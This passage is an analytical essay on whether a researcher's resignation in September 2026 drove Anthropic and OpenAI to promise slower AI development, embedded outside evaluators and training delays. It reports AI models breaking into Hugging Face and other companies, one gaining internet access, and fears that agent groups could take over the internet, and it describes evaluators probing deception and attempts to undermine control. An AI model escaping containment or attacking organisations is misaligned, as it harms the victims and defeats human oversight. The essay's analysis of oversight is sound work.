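1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
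3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would examine how the company trained its models, report incidents and check whether it kept its safety promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

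Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a group of AI agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

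Neither of the reasons Amodei gave was the resignation. That proves little about whether it influenced him, because a chief executive has good reason not to credit a critic who has just called his company irresponsible. But Amodei's reasons fit his explanation of why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models at that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

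Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

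Altman was responding to Amodei's essay, so the essay is a more direct cause of OpenAI's promise than the resignation is. OpenAI's response is also one of the fastest examples of the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, since it matched a rival's safety promise within hours, when ignoring that promise would have looked bad.

### What was already under way

The table below covers June to December 2026. In it, a statement makes no commitment, a promise commits the company to doing something later, and an action is something the company has already done. Most incident dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

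| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic suggests a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI | Statement |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | Incident |
| 28 July | Staff of several developers publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement |
| Late July | Altman says developers may have to pace AI | Statement |
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models broke into three organisations | Incident |
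| 5 August | Meta's AI is reported to have broken into another company | Incident |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Action |
| By 2 September | Anthropic temporarily changes its pace and says it will explain how it will support pacing | Action and promise |
| **8 September** | **Coxon resigns** | **Departure** |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators | Statement and promise |
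| 12 September | Altman promises access for outside evaluators | Promise |
| 12 September | Musk backs Amodei, as does Hassabis | Statement |
| 18 September | Google says Gemini broke into three companies in May | Incident |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Action |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Action |
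| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Promise |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR | Action |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it is delaying a training run | Action |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors | Promise |
| 30 November | Amodei publicises the training delay and announces a 14-day waiting period for new models | Action and promise |

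Much of what Amodei proposed was already under discussion before Coxon resigned. In June, Anthropic cited arms-control treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model for a slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said the leading developers would all have to take part and show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it.

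Altman, who had long favoured faster development, said on a podcast in July that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, Axios reported. He also said discussions about pacing had been going on for weeks before he endorsed Amodei's essay.

Evaluators had been preparing as well. METR published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders could investigate AI systems after an incident, and by August METR was working inside Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, describes a couple of months of work towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so that work must have begun well before Coxon resigned.

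Some version of Amodei's essay was probably coming anyway. The most useful clue is a post Anthropic had published by 2 September, in which the company cited the staff letter on pacing and said it would explain its own contribution "in the coming weeks" (Fortune, 2026).

The resignation may still have affected when Anthropic published. Suppose the company had planned to publish in the six weeks after 2 September, with every day equally likely. The chance of publishing within four days of Coxon's post would have been 4/42, or about 10 per cent. If the company instead hurried because of the resignation, that chance might have been 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought it 30 per cent likely that the resignation would affect the date should then raise that estimate to about 72 per cent.

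Those inputs are guesses, but the coincidence is fairly good evidence that the resignation affected when Anthropic made its commitment. It is weaker evidence that the resignation affected what Anthropic committed to, because the company might have made the same commitment three weeks later. Anthropic did become firmer over the summer. In June it wanted a slowdown by all the leading developers, and in September it adopted one measure on its own. Coxon could have caused that change, but so could other events between June and September.

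### What each explanation predicts

At least six pressures could have led companies to act. They predict different timing and different measures:

| Explanation | When companies would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity about Coxon | Within days of 8 September | Make visible promises about racing less |
| Break-ins by AI models | From late July, and after each new incident | Improve containment, monitoring and checks during training |
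| Faster AI-driven research | Gradually, from early summer | Limit the use of new models to build better ones |
| Staff pressure | From late July, and when staff object to a release | Support coordination and hold back models that staff distrust |
| Coming share sales | Before the sale | Reassure investors without losing revenue |
| Expected regulation | Around government decisions | Adopt likely rules early and ask for laws that bind rivals |

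The break-ins best explain OpenAI's pauses. The August pause came before Coxon's resignation, and OpenAI said the September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The break-ins also explain why companies would want evaluators on site. Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

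But the break-ins don't fully explain which companies acted. Meta and Google had incidents too, yet Anthropic and OpenAI led the way on embedded evaluators. Coxon had accused those two, which fits the publicity explanation, but they were also the two preparing share sales, and OpenAI's break-in was the most notorious. With so few companies, nobody can separate these influences.

Google disclosed its own incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. This is clearer evidence that outside attention changed a company's conduct than anything that followed Coxon's post. The disclosure caused Google some embarrassment but did not require it to spend anything on safety.

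Faster research is the best explanation for the waiting period. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The rule partly addresses Coxon's complaint that companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. But if publicity had been the main cause, Anthropic would have had most reason to announce the rule in September, when people were paying attention, instead of nearly 12 weeks after the resignation.

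By then, METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Staff pressure also had visible effects. Anthropic cited its employees' support for the July letter when it promised to say more about pacing. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Delaying a release can cost a company sales, so this concession was more expensive than most that staff had won before. Coxon may have made managers more willing to listen, but these researchers were objecting to a particular model and had probably seen how it behaved.

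The share sales may explain why caution didn't extend to Anthropic's products. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But a company that cared only about the sale would have had little reason to put off a training run just before it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic told investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

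The companies asked for laws that would bind everyone, which is consistent with their expecting regulation. On the day of the first essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models. Governments were already acting. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer-protection regulator, had opened an inquiry into AI developers by early October, and California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents of "loss of control".

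ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked its four assessors to its commitments under the White House Accord. Coxon may have had some influence through the Accord. Berkowitz described a surge of "public and congressional outrage" in the week Coxon resigned, and the administration obtained the Accord less than three weeks later. But the break-ins gave politicians the same reason to act, and the companies' statements can't show how much each contributed.

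### The training delay was decided earlier

Security concerns may explain Anthropic's training delay, which at first seems to be the best evidence that publicity led to a costly change. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risks in its filing for the share sale. It told investors that it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a rival or spy would need to copy the model. Amodei announced the delay later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), after an autumn of alarm about AI.

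Amodei later said the delay was also meant to improve alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted it. Coxon warned about companies racing to build superintelligence, which is a different danger from theft of a model. The delay came after his resignation, so he could have influenced it, but its stated purpose gives little reason to think he did.

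The announcement is easier to connect to publicity, because Anthropic described the delay as a business risk before the sale and as an example of responsible conduct afterwards.

The resignation therefore probably mainly affected when Amodei published his first essay and how quickly other executives agreed with him. Those responses came within days, answered a public alarm and required almost no resources from the companies at the time. The pauses, the halted release and the training delay did require resources, but each has a better explanation than the resignation.

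### What the evaluators can see

A promise made under pressure may still be valuable if the company keeps it. Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun 33 days after Amodei's promise. OpenAI announced its programme 65 days after Altman's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* name the organisations involved, and the evaluators and news reports add details:

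| Developer | Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams | Its findings, with limited redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, including attempts to break safeguards | Less than METR |
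| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during one very large training run | Its findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate | Its findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

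METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. Six METR employees have office space and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions. METR can publicly object to the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

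The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore get conclusions from people who saw the evidence, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

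Access to OpenAI is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will work there for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect trade secrets, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

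Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, described these conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

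Critics expect the assessors to miss things. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

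OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Publicity could explain the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it delivered, if the company made a strong promise while people were watching and a weaker one once it had to give something up. But genuine trade secrets would produce the same gap. Even Anthropic, which started working with METR more than two months before OpenAI, keeps its model architectures private.

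Transluce's project will last six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's also has an end date, whereas Amodei originally proposed ongoing access. An evaluator who leaves after a few weeks can review tests and records, but can't check whether the company keeps its promises the following year.

The independence of evaluators is a concern at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role at OpenAI looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered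 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so the minimum would be about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue at that rate. That amount would still pay for a lot of evaluation.

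Accounts differ on how many staff Anthropic has moved from capability work to safety. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports more than 100 transfers, while UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were in the process. Either way, the transfers are stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy or statement would be, because they take people off capability work. Amodei had promised in September to increase safety work, and the transfers help fulfil that promise, whatever led him to make it.

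### How much time the delays bought

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

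The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can still run smaller experiments and develop better methods, then apply what they learn once the large training run begins. On these figures, delaying pretraining by a week delays dangerous capabilities by less than half a day.

The 14-day waiting period could matter more if Anthropic keeps it. Lifland estimated that applying it throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates used the AI Futures Project's model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

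A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Gould and Bostock calculate that even the 60-day version would delay superintelligence by about four months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project can both be right, since a unilateral delay can take away much of a company's lead and still do little to slow the industry. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up almost half its lead while postponing dangerous capabilities by a few days.

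The number of days gained also does not measure what Anthropic did with the time. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws, according to UA.News. If those changes stop someone from stealing a dangerous model, the delay could be worth far more than forecasts of AI progress suggest.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and neither stopped all its work. Nolan reported that the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. That was about two weeks before Altman endorsed a slower pace.

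### Free to slow down

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, replied to the calls for pacing that the companies had always been free to slow down. He was right that no law prevented Anthropic or OpenAI, acting alone, from postponing a model, hiring more safety staff or giving evaluators access. Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can do some of this without a new law.

Slowing down together is legally harder than slowing down alone. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce or how hard they compete, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks's answer also doesn't remove the incentive to race, because a company that slows down alone still falls behind its rivals.

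Embedded evaluators could help companies keep to a slower pace without a formal agreement. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it could report publicly that each company was keeping to that pace, each would have more reason to continue. But METR's current assignment at OpenAI covers particular questions about alignment and monitoring, and it would need wider access to verify the pace of research across the company.

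In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to make safety rules binding on every frontier developer. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise in September, but when Anthropic announced a delay in November that could reduce its lead, OpenAI responded with a proposal.
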